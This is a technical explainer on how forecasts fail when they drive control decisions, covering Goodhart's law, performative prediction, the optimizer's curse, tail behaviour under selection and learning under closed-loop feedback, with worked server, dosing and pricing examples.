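# How learned forecasts fail when they control the systems they predict

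## The parts of a forecast-driven control loop

Many automated systems act on forecasts. A cloud provider predicts the next hour's traffic and starts servers to meet it, and a grid operator predicts electricity demand and schedules power stations. A statistical model that forecasts such quantities accurately when nobody acts on its output can become unreliable once that output determines what the system does. The economist Charles Goodhart described an early case of this problem in British monetary policy in 1975, and researchers in control engineering, statistics and machine learning have since studied it under several names.

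The controlled system, which control engineers call the plant, is what the controller acts on, such as a server pool, a power grid or a robot joint. The predictor is a model fitted to data to estimate a future quantity. The controller is the rule that turns forecasts and observations into actions. These parts form a closed loop when the actions affect the system and the resulting observations affect later actions. A lecture from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, contrasts this with open-loop control, in which the controller steers towards its setpoint without receiving measurements back.

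In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) writes the next state of the system as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where x is the state and u is the action. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) adds a predictor that maps the history so far to a forecast at each step. The controller uses that forecast to choose the next u.

### A forecast of 90% and a reading of 60%

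Suppose 10 servers share a website's traffic and each can handle 100 requests a second. The predictor forecasts 900 requests a second for the next hour, which would put the pool at 90% of its capacity. The controller receives that figure and adds 5 servers. Traffic does reach 900 requests a second, but 15 servers now share it, so the monitoring system records a load of 60%.

With demand D and n servers, the load is D/(100n), so the forecast of 90% was correct for 10 servers and the observed 60% is correct for 15. An engineer who subtracts one from the other will log an error of 30 percentage points, although the predictor got demand, the only uncertain quantity, exactly right. The 90% was a forecast of what happens without action. To choose a pool size, the controller needs a forecast of what happens under each size it might pick. Acting on the no-action forecast also removes the chance to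 check it, since nobody ever observes 10 servers under that hour's traffic. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictor as a causal intervention, because it alters the process that generates the outcomes.

Demand in this example is exogenous, meaning that the controller's actions do not affect it. Load is endogenous, because it falls when the controller adds servers. AWS makes the same distinction in *Advanced predictive scaling policy using custom metrics*, where it asks customers to forecast a total load that does not depend on the group's capacity. Whether a variable is exogenous depends on what the controller can affect. In LTH's water tank example, an engineer who operates the inlet valve controls the inflow, but for an engineer who operates only the outlet, the same inflow is a disturbance. Even demand is only roughly exogenous,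 since slow pages make some visitors reload and others leave.

Certainty equivalence means acting as if the estimated model were exactly right. If the operator wants a load of 60%, the certainty-equivalent controller computes 900/(100 × 0.6) = 15 servers and leaves no margin for error in the demand forecast or in the figure of 100 requests per server. If each server handles only 75, the 15 servers run at 80%. The experiments in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) also use certainty equivalence. The controller picks the actions that minimise a predicted cost, the sum of squared outputs and squared inputs over a fixed horizon, and applies them one step at a time. If the fitted model is so inaccurate that its controller fails to stabilise the real system, the long-run cost is infinite, and the experimenters have to cap it to compare predictors.

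### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The forecast of 90% was self-defeating because using it moved the outcome away from the forecast. A forecast is self-fulfilling if using it moves the outcome closer to what was predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an example of each in *Performative Prediction*. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service defeats its own forecast when it predicts an empty road and sends drivers there, filling it. Their survey covers the field of performative prediction, which studies predictions whose use changes the distribution of the data they predict.

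A single number, the feedback strength β, can describe the direction and size of the effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a model in which the average outcome equals a part that does not depend on the predictor plus β times the deployed forecast. Raising the deployed forecast by one unit therefore changes the average outcome by β. The average outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast if β is positive and in the opposite direction if β is negative.

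A forecast that triggers action can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecast is p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Because R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals its outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave this proof in 1954 in reply to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the proof.

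The server pool has such a point. If the controller sizes the pool to bring the forecast load to 60%, a load forecast of p leads to 10p/0.6 servers, and 900 requests load those servers to 0.54/p. A forecast of 90% produces a load of 60%, a forecast of 60% produces a load of 90%, and a forecast of about 73.5% comes true. Around 90%, raising the forecast by one point lowers the load by about two-thirds of a point, so β there is roughly −0.67. This calculation allows fractions of a server. If the controller rounds up to whole servers, the load jumps from 75% to 69% as the pool goes from 12 to 13 servers, so R is no longer continuous, and no load forecast comes true.

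The accurate forecast is also a poor one to act on, because it leaves the pool at 73.5% when the operator wanted 60%. In a far more general setting, Perdomo (2025) similarly concludes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always achievable, however the predictions influence the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

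In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, described the results as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The money supply had been fairly steadily related to prices and economic activity, but the relation broke down when policymakers tried to use it. In a later recollection, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledged that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened such relations anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns were worst for the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets.

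At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart proposed, as a throwaway joke, a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Most people now quote a more general version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits that generalisation to the anthropologist Strathern.

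The slogan is broader than Goodhart's law, and it is false as a general statement. As the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out, a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart's claim was about a relation between two quantities, where policymakers push one to move the other.

The server pool shows a regularity collapsing in this sense. While the pool stays at 10 servers, load reliably indicates demand, with 600 requests a second producing 60% load and 900 producing 90%. Once the controller holds load at 60%, demand of 600, 900 and 1,200 all give the same reading, so an analyst can no longer infer demand from load, even though the load readings are still accurate and nobody has manipulated them.

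Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic policy in 1976. The coefficients of an econometric model summarise how people made decisions under the old policy. People change how they decide when the policy changes, so economists cannot use coefficients estimated from past data to forecast what a new policy will do. The Lucas critique depends on people adapting to the policy, whereas the regularity in the server pool collapses even when no one adapts.

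### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into four categories by mechanism. They picture a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and selects the states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. They admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart discussed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) lists more rigorous later formalisations, but the four names are still used.

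Noise alone can cause the regressional variant. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, selecting for a high M also selects for a high error. Suppose an operator tests eight makes of server, each with a true capacity of 100 requests a second, and noise in the tests spreads the scores from 92 to 109. If the operator buys the make that scored 109, its capacity will still be 100 requests a second. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

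In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system to a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the simplest textbook queue, a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second has a mean response time of 1/(100 − arrivals) seconds, which is 20 milliseconds at 50 requests a second, 33 at 70, and 200 at 95. An engineer who fits a straight line to only the first two points will expect 50 milliseconds at 95. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure model insufficiency, and they distinguish it from a change in regime, where the underlying process itself differs beyond some boundary. A server pool crosses such a boundary if the sixteenth server takes it past the database's connection limit, because adding servers then no longer adds capacity.

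The causal variant arises from intervention. On past nights, low load per server coincided with fast pages because light traffic caused both. Tonight the database is the bottleneck, so the controller lowers the load per server by adding servers, but the pages stay slow. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who places windmills according to a model of wind speed, even though enough windmills will change the wind.

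In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own aims distorts the forecast. For example, if a company allots servers to its teams according to their reported traffic, a team that wants a larger share can send itself dummy requests. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) calculates how large the distortion becomes when people know the prediction formula. If the formula gives a feature the slope b, and shifting that feature by an amount a costs c·a²/2, the best shift is b/c and the prediction rises by b²/c. People therefore manipulate a feature more when the formula gives it more weight.

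Performative prediction overlaps with the causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues against treating it as merely the same idea under a new name. Self-fulfilling forecasts support this view, because acting on them can make a regularity look stronger, while Goodhart's law describes regularities that break down when used for control.

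### Four routes by which error grows

A predictor's error can grow in four ways in a forecast-driven loop. The first is the regressional effect again. A controller that compares noisy forecasts for many options and takes the option with the best one tends to choose an option that the predictor overrates.

Forecasts can also fail when the system enters states that differ from those in the training data. Engineers often have to collect data while an existing controller keeps the system stable. Lippi explains that when they hand control to a trained network, the system enters a different range of states from the one in the data. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and here the model's own actions cause it.

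Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely.

The last route is retraining, which means fitting the model again on data that the actions shaped while the previous version was in use. The lender that Pagan and colleagues describe learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. In the server pool, the log pairs 900 requests with a load of 60%. If the log omits the number of servers, a refitted predictor will forecast 60% the next time 900 requests are due, and the controller will not add servers.

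There are different kinds of evidence about these routes. A proof covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a particular pool satisfies them. Lippi shows that, near the system's equilibrium, imperfect parameters reduce a trained network's performance, but says that strongly nonlinear regimes would need further analysis.

In a simulation, unlike in reality, a researcher can run the same hour twice, once with 10 servers and once with 15, and can switch off one route to see how the others change. But the results may not hold for the real system. Pagan and colleagues also complain that simulation studies of feedback rest on ad hoc models whose assumptions are hard to compare.

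Field observations can establish that a failure happens in practice and how much damage it does. They are weaker evidence about its causes, because the records contain only the actions actually taken. Operators can tell from a deployed model's data whether refitting would improve it under current conditions, but in general, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, they can't tell how a different model would perform once deployed. To find that out, they have to vary the actions deliberately. AWS recommends that new users of its scaling product run the predictor for a while without letting it act, which tests the demand forecast but not the effect of adding servers.

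## How choosing the best predicted action selects the predictor's errors

The regressional effect arises even if the forecasts don't influence the outcomes and the system never leaves the conditions in the training data. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even when each estimate on its own is unbiased.

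### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

Suppose a controller has n options with true values μ₁ to μₙ, and the predictor gives them estimates V₁ to Vₙ. The estimates are unbiased, so if the predictor estimated the same option many times, the average would equal its true value. Let c be the option the controller chooses, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is really best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. V_c is at least V_b, because the controller chose c, and μ_c is at most μ_b, because b is the best option. Therefore

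V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side averages zero because b doesn't depend on the noise and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the predictor overrates the chosen option. Its average must therefore be at least zero, and is above zero whenever noise can change which option is chosen. Unbiasedness holds for an option fixed before the estimates are seen, but the controller uses the estimates to choose its option.

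The more options there are, the more the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value. If all the true values are equal and the errors are independent, the highest of n estimates falls below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that a single estimate does, because all n must fall below v. With normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for 2 options, 0.85 for 3, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. If a controller compares 10 plans that would each save $200, and its forecasts have a standard error of $20, the highest forecast will average about $231. With 100 plans it will average about $250. The average overestimate grows slowly because it never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations.

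Every plan in this example saves $200, so the operator's choice makes the budget wrong but doesn't reduce the savings. When true values differ, the predictor overrates the chosen option by less, but the operator can now lose value by choosing a worse option. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and an error with a standard deviation of 1. A mistake in the simulation made the figures in their article too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected ones. At Δ = 1, the chosen option's estimate is 0.54 too high on average, compared with 0.22 in the original article, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At Δ = 3, the estimate is 0.07 too high on average, and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

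Wrong choices at Δ = 1 lose at least 1 each and occur 27% of the time, so the average loss is at least 0.27. The chosen option's estimate V_c is at least as high as the best option's estimate V_b, so the loss μ_b − μ_c can't exceed the chosen option's error minus the best option's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, and the average loss can't exceed the average amount by which the chosen option is overrated. But *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomised experiments, treats reducing the bias in the winner's estimate and reducing the loss from picking the wrong option as separate objectives, and its authors did not expect one correction to be best for both.

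### Correcting the winning estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how true values vary before anyone sees the estimates. If true values are normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and errors are normal with variance σ², Bayes' rule gives an expected true value of

V × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

When the two variances are equal, the factor is one half, so an estimate of 3 implies an expected true value of 1.5. The correction removes the curse because it calculates the expected true values from the estimates, which the controller knows. The estimates determine which option wins, so once they are all known, knowing the winner adds no information about the true values.

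If every estimate is corrected by the same factor, the expected values change but the ranking doesn't. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and one option has an estimate of 3 with error variance 1, while another has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25. The corrected values are 1.5 and 1.6, so the controller should choose the option with the lower raw estimate. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gave a similar example with boxes of coins. Nine boxes held 45 coins each, but their labels could be wrong by up to 19, and the highest label read 60. A tenth box was correctly labeled 50, so choosing the box with the highest label would yield 45 coins instead of 50.

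The correction is only as good as the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst should get it. If true values have a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, an estimate of 3 implies an expected true value of 0.6, less than half the earlier answer. With many comparable options, an analyst can estimate the prior from the data. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the error variance, so if that total is 2 and the error variance is known to be 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia's statistics blog, describes an article with much the same analysis, which the post's author co-wrote and published a year after Smith and Winkler's. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) address the problem in online experiments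 at Meta, which use the same data to select a treatment and measure its effect. They adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

### When stronger selection stops paying

A controller that compares more options can choose a better one, even though it overrates its choice by more. If true values and errors both have a variance of 1, the highest of 10 estimates averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is true value and the rest is error. The highest of 100 averages 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value.

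Whether this continues depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values falls. Suppose the controller accepts only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold m. An option with a true value of 1 passes if its error is above m − 1, while one with a true value of 0 needs an error above m. The ratio of the first option's probability of passing to the second's measures how strongly the threshold favours the better option.

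| Distribution of the error | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x proportional to x^−2.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If prediction errors are normally distributed, raising the threshold for predicted value makes good options more likely to pass relative to bad ones. If the errors are exponential, that relative advantage stays constant. If they follow a power law, it shrinks, because an error large enough to lift a worthless option past a high threshold is almost as common as one large enough to lift a good option past it.

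El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derived what happens as the selection threshold tightens when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average true value of the selected options rises, then levels off. They call this weak Goodhart, because further selection is useless. With power-law errors, the average rises, then falls sharply, ending at what the controller would get by choosing at random. They call this strong Goodhart, because each tightening of the threshold past the peak does harm.

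If true values have no upper limit, we have to compare the tail of their distribution with the tail of the error distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a result for each side of this comparison, assuming errors are independent of true values.

- The average true value of the selected options grows without limit if the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, tends to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition.
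- The gain from selection vanishes if the error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it, and if the tail of the true values is thinner than the error's by a factor that grows faster than t.

Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if the true values have an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation between estimate and true value among the top options tends to 1.

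These results hold in the limit, which a real controller may never approach. For power-law errors and bounded true values, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection becomes counterproductive once the selected fraction is smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the true values. By that rule, if a predictor's estimates have a correlation of 0.99 with the truth, selecting less than the top 14% of options is counterproductive. The rule applies only to that case. In another of their examples, the ratio is 1/256 but the true values also have a tail, and the harm begins only at about the top one in four million. A controller that compares 100 plans an hour is not selective enough to reach that point.

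Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A predictor knows least about plans unlike any in its data, and those plans may also be the worst ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error vary with the true value. If both are normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

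When c = 0 and the variances are equal, the factor is again one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so options with very high estimates are worse than average, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues offer another light-tailed example, in which true values are standard normal and the predictor makes errors, with a variance of 4, only for options with true values between −1 and 1. Those mediocre options reach high scores far more often than good ones do. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value as the selection threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because the mediocre options with true values nearest 1 are the most likely to pass a high threshold, but the average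 still levels off. Dependence between error and true value can do much more damage when the errors have heavier tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, yet the average true value falls without limit as selection tightens, because the worst options have the heaviest error tails.

There is little direct evidence on whether real predictors have light or heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's replies, and found distributions consistent with light tails, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm and chose its settings with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shift a user's preferences. Over 100,000 settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction.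 The best setting had a true score of 56,539, but the one that the measure ranked highest had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence, but it shows that a measure can correlate strongly with true satisfaction overall and still rank a poor setting first.

### Choosing again at every step

A controller that plans ahead compares sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If it can add a server, remove one or do nothing each hour, it has 3 possible plans for the next hour and 59,049 for the next ten hours.

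Suppose a controller chooses among three equally good actions each hour for ten hours, and each forecast of an action's value has an independent error with standard deviation s. The plan with the highest forecast total takes the most overrated action every hour, so its forecast is too high by an average of 0.85s per hour, or 8.5s over ten hours. For a plan picked at random, the total error averages zero and has a standard deviation of only 3.2s. Random errors partly cancel over a fixed plan, but they accumulate over a plan chosen for its high forecast total.

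Many controllers carry out only the first action of each plan and then plan again. Errors from passing noise change each time the controller replans, but errors in the fitted model lead it to choose the same overrated action whenever the same situation returns, so they don't average out over many hours.

In Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, overestimates also spread from one estimate to another. The algorithm values an action by adding its immediate reward to the highest estimated value available in the next state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that this maximum is too high on average, that the update copies the excess into the current action's value, and that later updates pass it on to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind can cause the excess, including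 those from fitting an unsuitable type of function. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound for a simple problem with k actions and n trials, where the excess is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n. Each action gets about n/k trials, so its estimate has a standard error of about σ√(k/n), and taking the highest of k estimates adds the factor √(log k). Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, so the error that led to the choice no longer inflates the value.

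A shorter horizon also gives the planner fewer model errors to exploit. Planning algorithms often set the horizon through a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds on a bound by Nan Jiang and co-authors that uses the number of policies, or complete rules for acting, that could be best under some possible model of the system. A smaller γ reduces that number, so the planner has fewer policies to choose from that might exploit the model's errors, but it also neglects later consequences. With little data, limiting the effect of model errors matters more, and *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

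Looking further ahead can improve planning. Some planners simulate a few steps with a model and then use a learned estimate for the value of everything after that. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) reports that each extra simulated step makes the planner less dependent on errors in the value estimate, but simulating makes it dependent on errors in the model. The best number of steps, or horizon, therefore depends on whether the model or the value estimate is less accurate. Experiments are consistent with this. In *HaM-World* (2026), returns did not rise uniformly with the horizon, and in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), planning over long horizons worked best with the model that had the worst one-step predictions.

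### Errors that leave the decision unchanged

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that errors are independent across options. Smith and Winkler show why independence matters with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount d, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high by d/2 on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too low as often as too high, and the curse disappears. If they are always opposite, the chosen option's estimate is too high every time.

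A prediction error can have a part that all options share and a part specific to each option. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so only the specific part affects which option is chosen. If each error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of r, the specific part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r). For 10 equally good options with normally distributed errors, the chosen option is overrated by an average of 1.54σ when the errors are independent and 0.49σ when r = 0.9.

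A more accurate predictor can lead to worse choices. Suppose one predictor forecasts the cost of each plan with a standard error of $20, and its errors have a correlation of 0.99 between plans. Another has a standard error of $5 and independent errors. Shared errors don't change how the plans rank, and the errors specific to each plan are typically $2 for the first predictor and $5 for the second. The first will therefore choose the cheapest plan more often, even though its typical error is four times as large. For this reason, some proposed remedies weight calibration by the decisions it affects, or penalise options whose predictions are uncertain.

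An error in an input that all options share can affect some options more than others. If each server can handle 100 requests a second, a traffic forecast that is 100 requests a second too low understates the load by 10 percentage points for a pool of 10 servers, but by only 6.7 points for a pool of 15. This error favours the smaller pool and can change which pool is chosen. By contrast, an error in a fixed monthly licence fee changes the estimated cost of every pool size by the same amount.

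An error's size matters only relative to the gap between options. If the best plan is $50 cheaper than the next, errors of less than $25 in each plan's predicted cost can't change the choice, and errors in ranking the other plans don't matter. If two plans are nearly tied for best, an error of a few cents can change the choice, but the wrong plan then costs only a few cents more.

A shared error does change the decision when the controller compares the options with an alternative that doesn't share it. Suppose the predictor overstates the saving from every possible change to the pool by $20, and each change has a known cost of $30. The controller will still rank the changes correctly. But if the best one really saves $15, the forecast will be $35, and the controller will make that change and lose $15 instead of leaving the pool alone.

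## What control theory proves about models learned under feedback

A controller that chooses an action because of an overly optimistic forecast can recover if the resulting data contradict that forecast. But the controller also chooses the inputs in those data, and under some control rules the data never contradict the forecast. Several models can then fit the data equally well, no matter how much is collected, including models that would lead the controller to make the system unstable.

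### One log that fits many models

Suppose the state x of a system changes from one step to the next according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

where u is the controller's action. In a server pool, x could be the number of percentage points by which load exceeds its target, and u the change in load that the controller tries to produce by adding or removing servers. The true values are a = 1 and b = 1, so an excess persists until the controller removes it. An engineer who knows neither value collects data while an existing controller applies u = −0.5x. Putting that rule into the equation gives

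x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·x(t) + noise = 0.5·x(t) + noise.

The log therefore determines a − 0.5b, but not a or b separately. The pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.6, b = 0.2 both fit it. So does a = 0.5, b = 0, which would mean that the controller has no effect. With all three pairs, the forecast for the next state is half the current one, so the errors are identical. Testing on fresh data can't distinguish the pairs if those data are also collected under the old controller.

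The pairs produce different controllers when the engineer uses them to design a new one. A certainty-equivalent controller applies u = −(a/b)x to bring the next state to zero. With the true values this is u = −x, which removes an excess in one step. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 it is u = −3x, and the predicted next state is 0.6x − 0.6x = 0. The real next state is x − 3x = −2x, so an excess of 1 point becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and exceeds 1,000 points after ten steps.

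Some wrong pairs are harmless. For any pair that fits the log, the new controller multiplies the real state by 0.5 − 0.5/b at each step, where b is the engineer's estimate. The system fails to settle if that estimate is between −1 and 1/3. If b is overestimated at 2, the matching a is 1.5, the controller applies u = −0.75x, and the state still shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. Underestimating how strongly the system responds is the dangerous mistake here, because the controller then overreacts.

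A log that covers two different controllers is enough to determine a and b. If the engineer also records some hours under u = −0.8x, the state in those hours shrinks to 0.2 of its size at each step, so a − 0.8b = 0.2. Together with a − 0.5b = 0.5, this gives a = 1 and b = 1.

### How much variation the data need

Small random changes to the action have the same effect. Let the controller apply u = −0.5x + d, where d is random and unrelated to x. Then

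x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·x(t) + b·d(t) + noise,

and the response to d reveals b. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and d has one of 0.1, the engineer needs about 10,000 steps to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1. The combination a − 0.5b takes only about 75 steps. Raising the standard deviation of d to 0.5 cuts the 10,000 steps to 400, but it also increases the variance of x by about a quarter while the data collection lasts.

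Control engineers call sufficient variation of this kind persistent excitation. To check for it in this model, they would sum x², xu and u² over a stretch of the log and arrange the sums in a 2 × 2 matrix. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. Under u = −0.5x that eigenvalue is zero, because 0.5x + u is zero at every step. The data are persistently exciting if, for some fixed length, the smallest eigenvalue over every stretch of that length is above the same positive number.

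Least squares, the usual way to fit such models, can converge to the true values with much less. Hu and Ljung, in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, summarise a theorem that Lai and Wei proved in 1982. It requires every eigenvalue, calculated over the whole log, to grow without limit, and the smallest to outgrow the logarithm of the largest. den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, note that the first condition is enough when all the inputs are fixed in advance. The second matters when inputs depend on earlier data, as they do in a closed loop, and later work indicates that it can't simply be dropped.

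If the engineer in the example shrinks the variance of d in proportion to 1/t, the smallest eigenvalue grows like log t. This growth is unbounded but no faster than the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, so the theorem does not guarantee that the estimates converge. If the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the smallest eigenvalue grows like √t and the estimates converge.

### Inputs that follow unmeasured noise

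Varied inputs don't protect a model if they vary together with something the log omits. Suppose that load changes by y = b·u + w, where u is now the capacity an operator adds, b is −1, and w is a disturbance such as an advertising campaign. The operator sees campaigns coming and adds capacity of 0.5w, plus unrelated adjustments with the same variance as that response. The log records y and u but not w. Least squares converges to

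b + cov(u, w)/var(u) = −1 + 0.5/0.5 = 0,

taking the variance of w as 1. The fitted model therefore says that capacity has no effect on load, and a longer log only makes the engineer more confident of it. Without the unrelated adjustments, the estimate would be +1, as if adding capacity raised the load.

Noise with memory causes a similar bias, because the current state depends partly on earlier noise. Suppose b is known to be 1 and the noise in x(t+1) is e(t+1) + c·e(t), where the e's are independent. *Self tuning regulators* (1975) notes that the least-squares estimate of a is then unbiased when c = 0. When c is not 0, the estimate depends on which controller was running. If c is 0.5 and the true a is 1, the estimate converges to 1.21 on data collected under u = −0.5x and to 1.5 under u = −1.5x.

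The biased model can nevertheless produce a better controller than the true one. If the system keeps refitting a and applying u = −ax with the latest estimate, the estimate settles at 1.5 and the state equals the latest e. A controller that used the true value, 1, would leave the state at e(t+1) + 0.5e(t), whose variance is 25% higher. In the lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2018) presents this as a general property of the self-tuning regulator, a controller that repeatedly fits a model by least squares and acts on it. If its estimates converge and it has enough parameters, the output is uncorrelated with its own past beyond the system's delay. Operators can check this without knowing the true model. But the estimate of 1.5 is useful only for running this controller, and would give wrong forecasts of what would happen under another.

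### Controllers that stop learning

A controller can fail to discover its mistakes even if it refits its model after every step. In 1976, T. W. Anderson and John Taylor simulated a controller that fits a straight line to past inputs and responses, then chooses the input that the line predicts will give a target response. One possible use was adjusting a drug's dose to stabilise patients' responses. Their simulations suggested that the controller would find the right input. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that its inputs may instead converge to the edge of the permitted range.

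For example, suppose a patient's response equals the dose plus noise, and doses may range from 0 to 4. The target response is 2, so the right dose is 2. The first two doses are 3 and 4, and by chance the response to 3 is 5.5. Responses to 4 average 4, so the fitted line slopes downwards and reaches the target at a dose of about 5.3. That is above the limit, so the controller applies 4. Further observations at 4 confirm the average response there but can't correct the misleading observation at 3, so the line keeps sloping downwards and the controller keeps giving twice the right dose.

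An estimate can get stuck at a wrong value even when the input isn't at the edge of its range. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, studied a response y = θx + noise with no limits on x. The true θ was 2.5 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. The controller started with x = 1 and then always set x to one less than its current estimate of θ. If the estimate reaches 1, the input becomes zero, the response is only noise, and the estimate never changes again. A first noise value of −1.5, half a standard deviation below zero, brings the first estimate to 1. The estimate has zero probability of equaling 1 exactly, but near 1 the inputs are so small that it hardly changes and can converge to 1.

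In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 steps. Economists call this incomplete learning. Keskin and Zeevi proved that, in this linear model, either the sum of the squared inputs grows without limit and the estimate converges to the true value, or the sum stays finite and the estimate converges to the value at which the input is zero. The second outcome has a positive probability for every smooth control rule that keeps reacting to the estimate. It can't happen if the operator can rule out that value from the start, for instance because θ must exceed 1.5.

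A change in the system doesn't necessarily correct the controller's estimate. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true θ move back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, the estimate again settled at 1 in 20% of runs. The estimate escapes, in a suitable sense, if θ drifts away from the uninformative value faster than a critical rate.

Pricing has the same problem. Suppose a shop's daily sales average 100 − 10p at a price of p. Revenue is highest at a price of 5, which brings in 250 a day. If the shop charges 7, it sells 30 on average. A demand line of 60 − 4.29p also predicts sales of 30 at that price, but under this line 7 is the price that maximizes revenue. A shop that believes this line will keep charging 7 and earn 210 a day, and its average sales will match its forecast. The same calculation produces a self-confirming line for any other price at which the shop sells something.

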